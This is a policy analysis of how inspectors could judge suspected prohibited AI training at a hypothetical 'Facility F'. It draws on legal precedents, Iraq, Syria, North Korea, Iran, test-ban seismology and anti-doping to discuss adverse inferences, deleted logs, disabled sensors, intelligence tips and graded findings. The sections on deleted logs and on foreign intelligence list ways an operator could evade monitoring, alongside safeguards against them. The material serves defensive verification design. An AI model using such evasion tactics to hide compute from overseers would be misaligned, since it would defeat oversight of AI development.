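The Court held that a state's control over its territory does not prove that it knew what happened there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But the state may have to explain itself, and can't simply reply that it knows nothing. Because the state's control can prevent the victim from obtaining direct proof, the Court allows the victim "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences must still leave no room for reasonable doubt.

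Two sets of facts met that standard. The first was Albania's conduct. It kept a close watch on the channel and had fired towards British cruisers there in May. After the explosions, it protested against British minesweeping but not against the minefield, and it opened no investigation, whereas Greece appointed a commission at once. The second concerned whether the minelaying could have been noticed from shore. The Court's experts estimated that laying the mines had taken at least two hours, and the nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore. When the experts sent a small, blacked-out ship past an Albanian lookout post on a moonless night, observers on shore saw and heard it.

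The Court held Albania responsible, by eleven votes to five, because it must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. Judge Zoričić dissented, arguing that a new government with no experience of international practice might behave oddly for innocent reasons, and that nobody knew what the weather had been when the mines were laid. His first objection would have been strong if Albania's conduct had been the only evidence.

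In the same case, the Court asked Britain for naval orders that might have shown whether its ships were on a spying mission, and Britain refused on grounds of secrecy. The judges drew no conclusion from the refusal beyond what other evidence showed the ships had done. They also rejected Britain's claim that it could secure the mines as evidence by sweeping the channel against Albania's wishes. By the same reasoning, a refusal at Facility F would not entitle the accuser to send in its own agents to seize the logs.

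In *Bosnian Genocide*, the Court required "fully conclusive" proof but did not request the missing evidence, which was in blacked-out parts of the minutes of the Supreme Defence Council in Belgrade. Bosnia had asked the Court to order disclosure of the full minutes. IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?* quotes Bosnia's representative as saying that the Court thought it already had enough evidence. The Court drew no express inference from the blacked-out passages. Vice-President Al-Khasawneh wrote in his dissent that the Court had the power to request the full documents and that they could reasonably have been expected to shed light on the central question. Because the Court made no formal request, Serbia never defied it, which made an adverse inference harder to justify.

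The clearest rules come from *Canada – Aircraft* (1999), a trade dispute over Canadian support for regional jets. Brazil claimed that a Canadian export agency had subsidised a sale to a company called ASA. A panel asked Canada for the terms of the financing. Canada replied that Brazil had not yet made a prima facie case and that the panel's confidentiality rules were too weak.

The WTO's Appellate Body rejected both excuses. A panel may need the information to judge whether there is a prima facie case, so a party can't withhold it on the ground that there isn't one. Canada had itself proposed the confidentiality procedures, and the panel had adopted them with one change, at Brazil's request. Canada asked for the same procedures again on appeal.

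The Appellate Body then explained that an adverse inference is a conclusion that all the facts, including the refusal, must reasonably support, not a punishment. It saw no reason to doubt that the information existed, was relevant and was in Canada's possession. It added that panels should be willing to warn parties that a refusal may count against them. The Appellate Body wrote that it might well have made the inference itself, but it left the panel's finding of "not proven" in place because the panel had been entitled to decide that Brazil's other evidence was too weak.

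Canada therefore won on that point despite breaking its duty to provide information. The Appellate Body left Brazil free to bring a new complaint. In a later case, Brazil asked the panel at the start to obtain records of the agency's financing, citing Canada's refusal to produce evidence.

The three judgments suggest the following conditions for an adverse inference:

| Condition | Source | How Facility F could meet it |
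|---|---|---|
| The body has formally asked for the record | *Bosnian Genocide*, where the Court did not ask | An order for the job logs from 02:00 to 09:00 on 3 March |
| The record exists, is relevant and is in the party's hands | *Canada – Aircraft* | A rule that operators must keep such logs |
| The body has considered and rejected the party's excuse | *Canada – Aircraft* | An offer to read the logs on site, without customers' names |
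| The party knows that refusal may count against it | *Canada – Aircraft* | A warning in the order |
| Other evidence points the same way | *Corfu Channel* and *Canada – Aircraft* | A meter alarm, or a gap in the chip-hour account |

Drafters could also write the inference into the agreement. Under the WTO's subsidies agreement, panels in one type of dispute "should draw adverse inferences" from a failure to cooperate, but they must first consider advice on whether the requests were reasonable and what efforts the parties made to comply. A similar clause would give states fair notice, but it would still need the last condition in the table, because a refusal is equally weak evidence whether or not a treaty mentions it.

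### Iraq's missing records

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and destroy them under supervision. Iraq secretly destroyed many of them that summer, along with records that could have proved their destruction. Until 1995, it also denied having had a biological weapons programme.

In November 2002, UN Security Council Resolution 1441 gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply and 30 days to submit a complete declaration. Iraq handed over about 12,000 pages, but they did not account for all the missing weapons. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Council in February 2003 that one document suggested about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. He warned that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", but he did not rule it out. The United States and its allies invaded in March. The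 Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles, only a small number of old chemical munitions. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

The claim that Iraq had failed to cooperate was well founded, but the inference that it still had stockpiles was false. Missing records were weak evidence because Iraq would probably have lacked them whether or not it had stockpiles. Suppose Iraq was certain to fail to prove it had destroyed its weapons if it was still hiding them, and 80% likely to fail if it wasn't, because it had destroyed the records. The likelihood ratio would be 1.25, which would raise a 50% probability of hidden weapons to 56%. Iraq's earlier lies were a better reason for suspicion, but they raised the starting probability and did not make the missing records more informative.

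Iraq may also have had a reason to remain ambiguous. The Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons. A government without a secret AI model could likewise want its rivals to suspect it had one, so even deliberate evasion would not prove the model existed.

Other evidence can sometimes replace lost records. In early 2003, Iraq gave inspectors the names of 83 people who it said had helped destroy the chemical weapons, and it excavated the remains of bombs for them to examine. MIRI's draft tries to prevent the problem by forbidding states to destroy chips without supervision and by counting chips as working unless their destruction is certified. That presumption is reasonable for an inventory, but in Iraq it would have counted thousands of destroyed weapons as still existing. Drafters could let a state rebut it with physical remains, such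 as chip fragments with legible serial numbers. They should not treat a missing destruction certificate as evidence that somebody trained a model.

### Syria's demolished reactor

Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria in September 2007. Syria denied that the building had been a nuclear reactor, cleared the ruins and put up a new building on the site. It let IAEA inspectors visit once, in June 2008, then refused access to Dair Alzour and three related sites. The inspectors' samples contained man-made uranium particles, which Syria said came from Israeli missiles.

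In May 2011, the IAEA judged that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. A month later, the agency's Board of Governors found Syria in noncompliance and reported it to the Security Council. This finding concerned the hidden activity itself, unlike the Board's first finding against Iran in 2025. The agency had evidence apart from Syria's obstruction, including satellite pictures, the building's design, its supply of cooling water and the uranium particles.

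The case then stalled for years because of the civil war and the Assad government's lack of cooperation, according to Mediafax's *Siria construia în secret un reactor nuclear sub regimul lui Bashar al-Assad*. Assad fell in late 2024, and the new government opened the site. In August 2026, inspectors saw excavated cooling infrastructure there that the agency's report called "consistent with a nuclear reactor", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*. Inspectors also found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes in fuel rods. The agency established that the former authorities had failed to report the reactor, a plant for making its fuel and a fuel store, according to ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026).

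The 2011 judgment was therefore correct. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, also did not rule out that the Syrian authorities had set off explosions at the site to prevent an investigation, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast. Such explosions would be strong evidence of concealment, but the agency had reached its 2011 judgment without that evidence.

Inspectors could not infer from Syria's obstruction how much it was hiding, or why. They learned the size of the fuel stock only after Syria disclosed a second location. Grossi said that the nearly finished reactor was of a type that could quickly produce material usable in nuclear weapons (Murphy, 2026). But he also said that "intentions cannot be judged", according to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*. Similarly, a refusal at Facility F might suggest that the operator had something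 to hide, but it could not show that a run had reached 10²⁴ FLOP.

Two cases are too few to measure how often such inferences are right, but they show why the last condition in the table matters. The evidence against Syria concerned a particular building and would have been fairly strong even if Syria had cooperated. In Iraq's case, governments treated gaps in old accounts as evidence of present stockpiles.

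### Deleted logs, disabled sensors and moved chips

Suppose inspectors ask for Facility F's logs from the seven hours when the meter recorded a regular pattern resembling that of training, and the logs are gone. The operator may have deleted them on schedule, lost them by accident, or destroyed them after learning of the request.

| Why the logs are missing | What inspectors can check | Breach of the record-keeping rules? | Value as evidence of training |
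|---|---|---|---|
| Routine deletion after the required period | The deletion schedule, filed in advance | No | None |
| Accident during the required period | Fault reports, backups and damage to other records | Possibly, if the operator was careless | Depends on how well the gap matches the alarm |
| Deletion after notice | The times of the notice and the deletion, and who ordered it | Yes, a serious one | Potentially strong, though the operator may have been hiding something else |

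These categories are easy to confuse if the agreement has no retention rule. An operator that destroyed its logs yesterday can say that it always deletes them after 30 days, and inspectors may be unable to disprove it. If the agreement requires operators to keep logs for a fixed, longer period, an operator that gives this excuse admits that it broke the rules.

The rule should also require the operator to stop all deletion once it receives notice of an anomaly. If the operator sends inspectors a hash of each day's logs, the inspectors can later prove that a log existed without having read it. A timestamped notice and a signed record of deletions would then show whether the operator deleted a log before or after the notice. Inspectors should send the notice before they ask any questions, because questions could alert a guilty operator and give it time to delete the logs before the duty to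 keep them began.

An accidental loss of records can look more suspicious than it is. Suppose faults destroy 1% of log entries at random, so an innocent operator has roughly a 1% chance of having lost the entries inspectors want, while a guilty operator would delete them half the time. The loss is then 50 times as likely if the operator is guilty, which raises a 3.1% chance of a violation to 62%. But one electrical fault might have both disturbed the chips' readings, causing a false alarm, and crashed the logging server. If a quarter of false alarms came with lost logs, the loss would be only twice as likely under guilt, and the chance of a violation would be about 6%. Inspectors should therefore look for a shared cause before treating the coincidence as suspicious.

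Deletion of records after notice rules out accident, but the motive may have been something other than hiding prohibited training. An employee might have been hiding a customer's trade secrets, billing fraud or a small training job that the operator had failed to list. The body could immediately find a breach of the duty to keep records, but it would need other evidence, such as backups, network records or testimony, to find prohibited training.

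A disabled sensor could hide an offence even if the outage is short, because Facility F can pass the reporting limit in 42 minutes. An agreement could require the chips to slow down automatically until somebody repairs or replaces the sensor. A dishonest operator would then gain little by cutting the cable, although an innocent one would lose some working time after a real fault. Inspectors should also check whether a sensor on a separate power supply failed at the same time. If it did, and the electricity company's meter still showed heavy use, a fault would be a less plausible explanation.

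Moving chips without the required notice, or without giving inspectors a chance to observe, breaches MIRI's draft. In an emergency, the state may move them first but must report the move as soon as it can and let inspectors verify it afterwards. If a fire forced Facility F to move 1,000 chips, the state should be able to produce all of them quickly, with matching serial numbers. The case for an adverse inference would be stronger if the chips left just after inspectors announced a visit, or if some never reappeared. To guard against such removals, the draft allows officials to watch a suspected site during the 24 hours before access and to search people and vehicles that leave it.

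The host state's response can also show whether it was involved. In *Corfu Channel*, Albania's failure to investigate counted against it. If Facility F's operator destroyed its logs, a government that promptly secured the backups, questioned the staff and invited inspectors in would have a good argument that the operator had acted alone. Inaction would make it easier to suspect that the government had known, but would not prove that anyone had trained a model.

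## Can national intelligence count as evidence?

If Facility F's host state withholds its records, an accuser may still have information it collected itself. Arms-control treaties use the term "national technical means" for a state's own satellites, signals collection and other remote intelligence. The draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website includes cyber capabilities in the term and calls the parties' own information gathering a key source for the inspecting agency.

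### What a foreign service could see

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes five methods that a state could use without the suspect's permission, along with ways to evade them. The table adds intercepted communications, which the paper does not treat separately.

| Source | Existence and size of a site | Kind of work done there | Possible evasion |
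|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared pictures | Buildings, cooling units, heat | Almost nothing | Build underground, pump heat into a lake |
| Electricity data | Total power, and so rough capacity | Little, unless the readings are very frequent | Build inside a power plant |
| Customs and financial records | Numbers and types of chips | Little | Use shell companies, older chips or home-made ones |
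| Intercepted communications | Orders, staffing, locations | Possibly direct, such as an instruction to relabel jobs | Encrypt messages |
| Human sources | Location and layout | Possibly direct, such as an engineer's account of a job | Keep the team small and secretive |

Most of these sources are better at finding a secret site than at showing what a known site does. Facility F is registered, so pictures of its buildings would add nothing. An infrared satellite might show that the halls are as hot at 03:00 as at noon, but serving customers on other continents would produce the same heat. Electricity data could help only if a spy obtained at least two readings a second, the rate the facility-meter test needs to detect the regular rise and fall in power during training. Intelligence about the kind of work Facility F does would therefore probably come from people or their messages, and governments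 are especially reluctant to reveal those sources.

### Evidence that nobody else can test

An accuser that publishes an intercepted message shows the operator which channel it can read. Describing a human source in any detail may get that person arrested. So the accuser tends to offer only a conclusion, which the accused state cannot test. Other governments, most of which have little intelligence collection of their own, cannot tell whether the accuser is right, mistaken or lying. Commercial satellite pictures are a partial exception, because anyone can buy them and the best show details smaller than a metre.

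A body that has the documents themselves can sometimes expose a forgery that it could not detect from a summary. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US government cited papers about uranium from Niger. According to Inter Press Service, the IAEA compared the papers' form, format, contents and signatures with other correspondence and concluded that they were fabricated.

Secrecy also limits how much a tip can prove. Suppose an intelligence service would report half of all real violations but would also, through error or invention, report 5% of innocent sites. Its tip then has a likelihood ratio of 10, which raises a 1 in 1,000 chance of a violation to only about 1%. Extra detail helps only if a mistaken or dishonest accuser would struggle to supply it. A second government's report may not help, since allied services share information. If neither government will name its source, the body cannot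 tell whether both reports came from the same one.

### North Korea, 1993

North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium at its main laboratory only once, in 1990. By July 1992, the agency's own samples contradicted this. Hans Blix, then head of the agency, told the UN Security Council in a briefing that the declared plutonium and waste were like "two gloves which don't match" (IAEA, 1993). The mismatch pointed to undeclared plutonium, although the analysis could not show whether it was grams or kilograms.

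Because of these inconsistencies, the agency took a keen interest in a third party's information about possible waste sites. In September 1992, officials visited two suspected sites and dropped one after concluding that it had nothing to do with nuclear work. The other looked like a one-storey building containing military equipment, but satellite pictures taken during construction showed a lower storey that landscaping had since hidden. Later pictures showed earth covering another location, whose layout resembled that of a waste site near Baghdad that the agency already knew. According to a recollection published by PNNL, a US national laboratory, Russia had supplied both the Korean and the Iraqi facilities, which made the comparison easier.

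The agency's Board of Governors saw the pictures in closed session in February 1993 and, without a vote, called for access. North Korea had already objected to the use of third-party information. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the agency replied that it could not ignore the information because its samples had cast doubt on the declaration. North Korea then accused the United States of fabricating the intelligence and said that accepting the inspection would legitimise espionage.

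On 1 April, the Board found North Korea in noncompliance because it had refused access, and added that the agency could not rule out diversion. The Board could make both findings without deciding what was under the building. Inspectors had used the pictures to choose where to look, and the refusal was documented. They had also found a reason for suspicion before they relied on any national intelligence. A gap in Facility F's chip-hour account could likewise give inspectors a reason for suspicion before any tip from a foreign government.

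### Iran's alleged weapons studies

The IAEA relied more heavily on intelligence in its investigation of Iran's alleged weapons studies, which began well before its questions about uranium particles at undeclared sites. In 2005, it learned of documents from a member state. The collection eventually came to more than 1,000 pages and described work on a uranium compound, tests of high explosives and the redesign of a missile to carry a new payload.

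Iran answered in 2008 with a 117-page submission. It accepted that some names of people, places and organisations were correct but called the allegations forgeries, citing mainly faults in the documents' form and format. It also complained that it could not prove the forgery because it had seen electronic versions but received no copies. At meetings in Tehran in August 2008, the IAEA said it regretted that it could not provide copies. It asked Iran to mark which parts were true and which were fabricated, and requested access to the people named. ElBaradei (2008), in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*, reported Iran's request for originals or copies and appealed to the states that had supplied the documents.

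The agency's request was partly fair, because Iran did not need copies to explain its own projects. But Iran could not have experts examine a document it had only been shown. Identifying which parts were true might also have exposed secrets about conventional missiles, though the agency offered to help protect them.

In its November report, the IAEA (2011) explained how it had checked the material. It questioned the state that supplied it about its forensic tests and underlying sources. More than ten member states provided further information, including financial records and details of procurement and travel. The agency also used satellite images, its own inspections and interviews, including one with a leading member of the smuggling network that had supplied Iran. The information was consistent on technical content, people and dates, and the agency judged it to be "overall, credible".

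Some of these checks were stronger than others. The agency gathered the interview evidence itself, whereas some of the ten governments might have relied on the same sources. The agency also confirmed that a method of setting off explosives described in the material existed. That made the material technically plausible, but a skilled forger could also have described a real method. In an article critical of the agency, Inter Press Service objected that the agency seemed unconcerned about missing security markings and seals. It also reported that Iran had provided evidence of forged handwriting on one letter.

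In its 2011 report, the IAEA expressed "serious concerns" and asked Iran for clarification. It did not treat the documents as proof that Iran had diverted nuclear material.

### Satellites and informants in the draft agreement

States that rely on satellites for verification want other states not to interfere with the satellites or hide what they would see. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties, using a database from Uppsala University. All ten clauses against interference with national technical means, such as satellites, and all seven bans on concealment were in bilateral treaties. However, the sample is incomplete. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, for example, had many parties and contained both kinds of clause.

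The bilateral clauses suited two powers that could watch each other. MIRI's draft would extend the same duties to every party, so even states without satellites would promise not to obstruct surveillance they could not carry out themselves. In return, they would get a central information division that could receive and analyse intelligence from all parties. The Executive Council could use this analysis to propose a challenge inspection without a formal accusation from any state. Andersson Sundén and colleagues go further and suggest triggering inspections automatically.

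But the draft does not require states to give the division what they collect, so an accuser could submit an incriminating message and withhold one that cleared Facility F. Including cyber capabilities creates another difficulty, because a state can easily avoid interfering with a satellite, but it is unclear whether it should also leave a foreign intruder in Facility F's network. The draft protects only collection that is consistent with international law, and states would probably disagree about whether this covers hacking. Drafters should at least specify that ordinary encryption and network security do not count as concealment.

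The division would also let informants report confidentially, and anonymously if they wished. States would have to protect informants and their families from retaliation, offer them asylum, and treat any contract forbidding such reports as void. The draft mentions incentives but doesn't set a reward. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people shared $83 million after reporting that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' funds.

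An engineer from Facility F could be a better source than an intercepted message, because inspectors can ask follow-up questions and check the job numbers the engineer gives them. But engineers can be wrong or have a grudge, and large rewards would attract false reports unless the agency paid only for verified information. An intelligence service could also submit its own claim anonymously through the channel, making one source look like two. Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular interviews with staff. Interviewing many employees would make it harder for the operator to tell who had talked.

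### Four rules for one tip

Suppose a government claims that Facility F trains a model every night between midnight and 08:00, but won't reveal its source. At 40% of peak speed, all 10,000 chips would need nine such nights to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The body could treat the tip in four ways:

- It could use the tip only to start an inquiry.
- It could count the tip as evidence once independent evidence supported it.
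- It could count the tip after a panel of security-cleared experts had examined the raw intelligence.
- It could admit the tip immediately but give it less weight.

The table shows the chance of a violation under each rule, given a starting chance of 1 in 1,000. The calculations use a likelihood ratio of 10 for the tip, or 3 at reduced weight, and 870 for the facility meter's alarm. They also assume that the panel would approve 80% of tips about real violations and 20% of tips about innocent sites.

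| Rule | Tip alone | Tip plus a meter alarm in the same hours |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for inquiry only | 0.1% | 47% |
| Evidence if corroborated | 0.1% | 90% |
| Evidence after the panel approves it | 4% | 97% |
| Full admission with reduced weight | 0.3% | 72% |

The last column assumes that the tip and the alarm are independent. They would not be if the accuser had heard about the alarm first. They would also not be independent if the same job caused both. For example, an honest employee might mistake a nightly bulk evaluation for training, and that evaluation could also set off the meter's alarm.

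A **trigger-only** rule sacrifices little at Facility F, where inspectors already have access. Without a tip, they would have to re-run about 31 of the month's roughly 600 seventy-minute segments for a 95% chance of checking one that concealed the run. If a tip named the right nine nights, nearly every segment from those nights would conceal part of the run, so re-running two or three should be enough. Inspectors should mix these with segments from other hours, since checking only those nights would reveal to the operator that someone had talked. The rule works less well for a suspected secret site, where inspectors have no records to check and the host can refuse entry.

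Corroborating evidence must have a different origin and bear on the point in dispute. Heat from the building at night would not corroborate the tip, because the operator admits that the chips are running. Missing chip-hours on the same nights would, as would network traffic that looked like parameter updates. In Iran's case, the correct names gave the IAEA a reason to take the documents seriously, but they did not show that the alleged work had taken place.

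A panel of experts with security clearances could ask how the source knew about the training, whether anyone had altered the files, and whether another government's report came from the same person. Finding experts whom both sides trust would be difficult. American agencies would be unlikely to show raw intercepts to a Chinese panellist, or Chinese agencies to an American. *Amano's New Report Repetition of Unfounded Claims*, an Iranian commentary carried by Iran Watch, claims that Iran repeatedly asked for an independent team to examine the weapons documents and that the United States always opposed it. The account is partisan, but the obstacle it describes is plausible. The panel would also see only the files that the accuser chose to show it.

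Giving intelligence reduced weight avoids a dispute over admission, but members would still disagree about how much to discount it. In the meter alarm example, a member allied with the accuser who gave the tip a likelihood ratio of 30 would put the chance of a violation at 96%. A member who gave the tip no weight would stay at 47%, the estimate from the alarm alone. The accused state could not challenge either estimate without knowing the tip's source.

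The trigger rule is the safest basis for findings that could lead to sanctions or force. Under the corroboration rule, a guess about the reliability of a secret source raises the probability in the example from 47% to about 90%, the threshold used earlier for an armed strike. Corroborated intelligence could still justify a reversible step, such as slowing the chips for a few days, if the host state saw the supporting evidence and had a chance to answer it.

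### States that act alone

No rule of evidence can stop a government from acting on intelligence it trusts. MIRI's draft lets any party take protective action on "credible evidence", without saying who else must find it credible. A government might argue that a three-day run leaves no time for a panel, that it would lose its source if it disclosed the intelligence, and that it has a duty to protect its own people. If the source is good and the run is dangerous, waiting for the body could be a worse mistake than acting without it. This is also an argument for letting the body consider intelligence, since a government that expects it to ignore a tip has less reason to consult it.

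However, a state that acts alone can destroy the evidence needed to check its intelligence. After the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025, the IAEA "lost continuity of knowledge" about declared nuclear material at the affected sites, according to Associated Press' *UN watchdog hasnt been able to verify Irans stockpile* (2025). A strike on Facility F could likewise destroy the logs and chips that would have confirmed or refuted the tip.

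An agreement could require a state to send the body a hash of its intelligence file before acting, and to show the file to a cleared panel afterwards. The hash would reveal nothing about the source, and sending it would take seconds. It would let the panel detect whether the state had rewritten the file to match what investigators later found at a destroyed site, but it would not prove that the intelligence was true.

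## Should findings come in degrees of confidence?

If a body judging Facility F can find only "violation" or "no violation", its finding doesn't show how confident it is. Suppose it finds a violation whenever the probability is above 50%. It would then announce the same result at 60% as at 95%, although it would be wrong 40% of the time in the first case and only 5% of the time in the second. If the threshold were 98%, both cases would end in "no violation", the same result as for a site where inspectors had noticed nothing odd.

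A single verdict also works poorly when different responses require different standards of proof. Other governments can't tell from "no violation" whether the chance of a violation was 0.1%, in which case they can leave Facility F alone, or 47%, in which case they should probably send more inspectors. And a body that fears a public mistake can avoid one by setting its threshold very high and finding no violations. A graded verdict, which states how confident the body is, lets it report a suspicion without calling it proof.

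### Grades already in use

The US government reports to Congress every year on whether other countries keep their arms-control agreements. The April 2025 edition, the State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), has two main grades. The United States finds a "violation" when it has determined that an act or omission is contrary to a state's obligations. It finds a "compliance concern" when it has reason to believe a state may not have complied, but is too unsure of the facts or the law to decide. This edition was still the latest in February 2026, according to The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*.

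The State Department grades compliance with each obligation separately. It found Iran in violation of its duty to accept nuclear safeguards, but judged that Iran was not manufacturing a nuclear weapon, which a different article forbids. It said Chinese military research on toxins "raises concern" under the Biological Weapons Convention, and found North Korea in violation of the same treaty. It concluded that the evidence did not support a finding that Burma had broken the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2024, though it remained worried about past nuclear work.

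The grade "concern" could describe a 10% suspicion or an 85% one. Critics have attacked the reports from both sides. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticizes one edition for offering little evidence for its accusations. The Heritage Foundation's *Annual Compliance Report* says that findings such as "unclear" damage American security. Stating a probability, with reasons, would partly answer both criticisms.

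A recent accusation against China shows why it matters what a statement of confidence refers to. In 2019 the United States had only "concerns" about Chinese nuclear testing, and in April 2025 it reported no new issues. In February 2026 an American official directly accused China of conducting nuclear explosive tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. A colleague then released details of a magnitude 2.75 event at China's test site in June 2020. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). He expressed strong confidence that the event was an explosion, but the charge also requires the explosion to have been nuclear. An international monitoring group had said it detected no such test, according to Ynet's *US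 claims China conducted secret nuclear weapons test in 2020* (2026).

American intelligence analysts have a more exact vocabulary. Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and ties each term to a range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
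| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, the IAEA's "very likely" for Syria's reactor would have meant 80–95%, although the agency does not work under the directive.

ODNI also requires analysts to distinguish how likely a judgment is to be right from their confidence in its basis, and not to state both in the same sentence. This distinction would be useful at Facility F. A 47% chance of a violation is the same likelihood whether the estimate is based on a well-tested meter or on guesses about an anonymous source, but one new document could change the second estimate far more. Analysts must also consider alternative explanations, say what evidence would change their minds, and not avoid hard judgments for fear of being wrong.

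Fixed definitions help because people attach different numbers to the same word. In a CIA survey, the most common reading of "highly likely" was 90% among analysts but 80% among policy staff. Percentages would remove the ambiguity, and according to a CIA article, the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried them in two of its main publications in 1976. But people may not follow official definitions. A former practitioner writes in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny share of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used the official scale. They also object that bands with edges at 55% require more precision than anyone has.

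A confidence label also does not improve weak analysis. According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons used confidence language without explaining it. Readers could not tell what the analysts' confidence was based on.

The IAEA grades its conclusions by how much they cover rather than by confidence. For 75 states in 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. This "broader conclusion" requires the agency to find no diversion of declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities. For another 61 states that had also accepted its wider inspection powers, it could reach a conclusion only about declared material. For 2025, it could draw no conclusion about previously declared material at several Iranian facilities, according to an EU statement to its Board.

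A state can fail to get the broader conclusion without being accused of anything. In the same statement, the EU regretted that Ukraine did not receive it and praised Ukraine's cooperation during the war. An AI body could likewise report that it had verified Facility F's declared work, and separately that it could not say whether the host state had undeclared chips.

### "Likely" violations of a 150-kiloton limit

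The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 banned American and Soviet underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. Like a FLOP limit, it set an exact limit on a quantity that outsiders could not measure precisely. The number was a political choice. A member of the Soviet delegation recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that the negotiators left the choice to the two leaders, and that he had expected 100, 200 or 300 kilotons.

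Weapon designers could not predict a yield exactly, so an honest state might exceed the limit. The two governments therefore recorded an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations about them. An AI agreement could make the same allowance for declared runs. If a monitored run of 9.8 × 10²³ FLOP had to repeat some steps after a hardware fault and finished at 1.01 × 10²⁴, the developer would have to explain the excess, but its government would not be in violation. The allowance should not extend to undeclared runs, because their owners could claim that any excess was an accident.

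In January 1984, the Reagan administration sent Congress graded findings on Soviet compliance with arms control agreements (Reagan Library, 1984). It had determined that the Soviet Union was violating several agreements, and it also found that the Soviet Union had "almost certainly" violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, had "probably" violated two limits in another treaty, and was "likely" to have exceeded the 150-kiloton limit. It reaffirmed the "likely" finding a year later (Reagan Library, 1985). Readers had no obvious way to tell whether "likely" was weaker than "probably", though Directive 203 now puts both words in the same probability band.

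The evidence for the test-ban finding came from earthquake-recording stations outside the Soviet Union. The estimates had an uncertainty factor of two. According to a Federation of American Scientists document, this meant that after a reading of 150 kilotons, an analyst could be 95% certain that the true yield was between 75 and 300 kilotons. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and nothing else is known about the test, a reading of 200 kilotons means about a 79% chance that the test broke the limit, which could fairly be called "likely".

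A state that always tests at exactly the 150-kiloton limit would produce readings above it half the time. In ten such tests, there would be a 54% chance of at least one reading above 250 kilotons. An accuser who picked out the highest reading would therefore have very little evidence of a violation, even if that reading was far above the limit. The whole series of readings is a better guide, because random errors partly cancel. If ten tests of the same size averaged 200 kilotons, the chance that their true yield was above 150 kilotons would rise to more than 99%.

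That calculation fails if all ten readings share an error, because averaging more tests would make analysts more confident without correcting it. The dispute was about such an error. Analysts had learned to convert seismic magnitude into yield at the Nevada test site, where the rock absorbs more of the signal than it does at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so the same explosion looked bigger in Kazakhstan. Magnitude rises by roughly 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, so a difference of only 0.3 between the sites would inflate every Soviet estimate by a factor of 2.5. Even a factor of 1.5 would turn a true yield of 133 kilotons into the average of 200.

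In 1977 the Carter administration introduced a correction for this. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* describes the correction as a way to avoid challenging the Soviet Union, because tests that had appeared to be around 300 kilotons were now declared compliant. It also argues that the pattern of tests at one site strongly suggested cheating. Evernden and Marsh's *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987) reaches the opposite conclusion and attributes the claims of cheating to a failure to account properly for the geology. The Federation of American Scientists document calls the evidence against the "likely violation" finding "overwhelming".

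The seismologists seem to have been right about the calibration, but the correction's critics had a legitimate worry that a government that adjusts its instruments after seeing the readings can reach whatever verdict it prefers. A joint measurement leaves less room for that. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. They measured how fast the shock wave crushed a cable lowered into a hole near the device, which gave the yield without relying on signals that had passed through thousands of kilometres of rock. Seismic stations recorded the same explosions, so each side could compare the distant and close readings.

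Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols in June 1990, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiments with making ratification possible that December. The parties to an AI agreement could also begin with a joint experiment. They would measure a declared training run of known size at a site like Facility F, first with probes at the chips and then with the outside meter. That way, they would agree on the calibration before any dispute over a violation.

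### From an odd blood test to a doping verdict

In sport, the Athlete Biological Passport provides a way to get from a statistical warning to a verdict in steps. The World Anti-Doping Agency introduced it in 2009. It tracks measures of an athlete's blood over months and years rather than testing for a drug. These include haemoglobin, which carries oxygen, and the share of red cells that are newly formed. A transfusion raises haemoglobin and then lowers the share of new cells.

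1. A statistical model predicts a range for each athlete from that person's earlier samples. A result outside the range that should contain 99% of normal values is an outlier.
2. An expert reviews the profile without knowing whose it is. The expert may consider it normal, suspicious, likely doping or likely due to a medical condition. If the answer is likely doping, two more experts join, and the case goes ahead only if all three agree.
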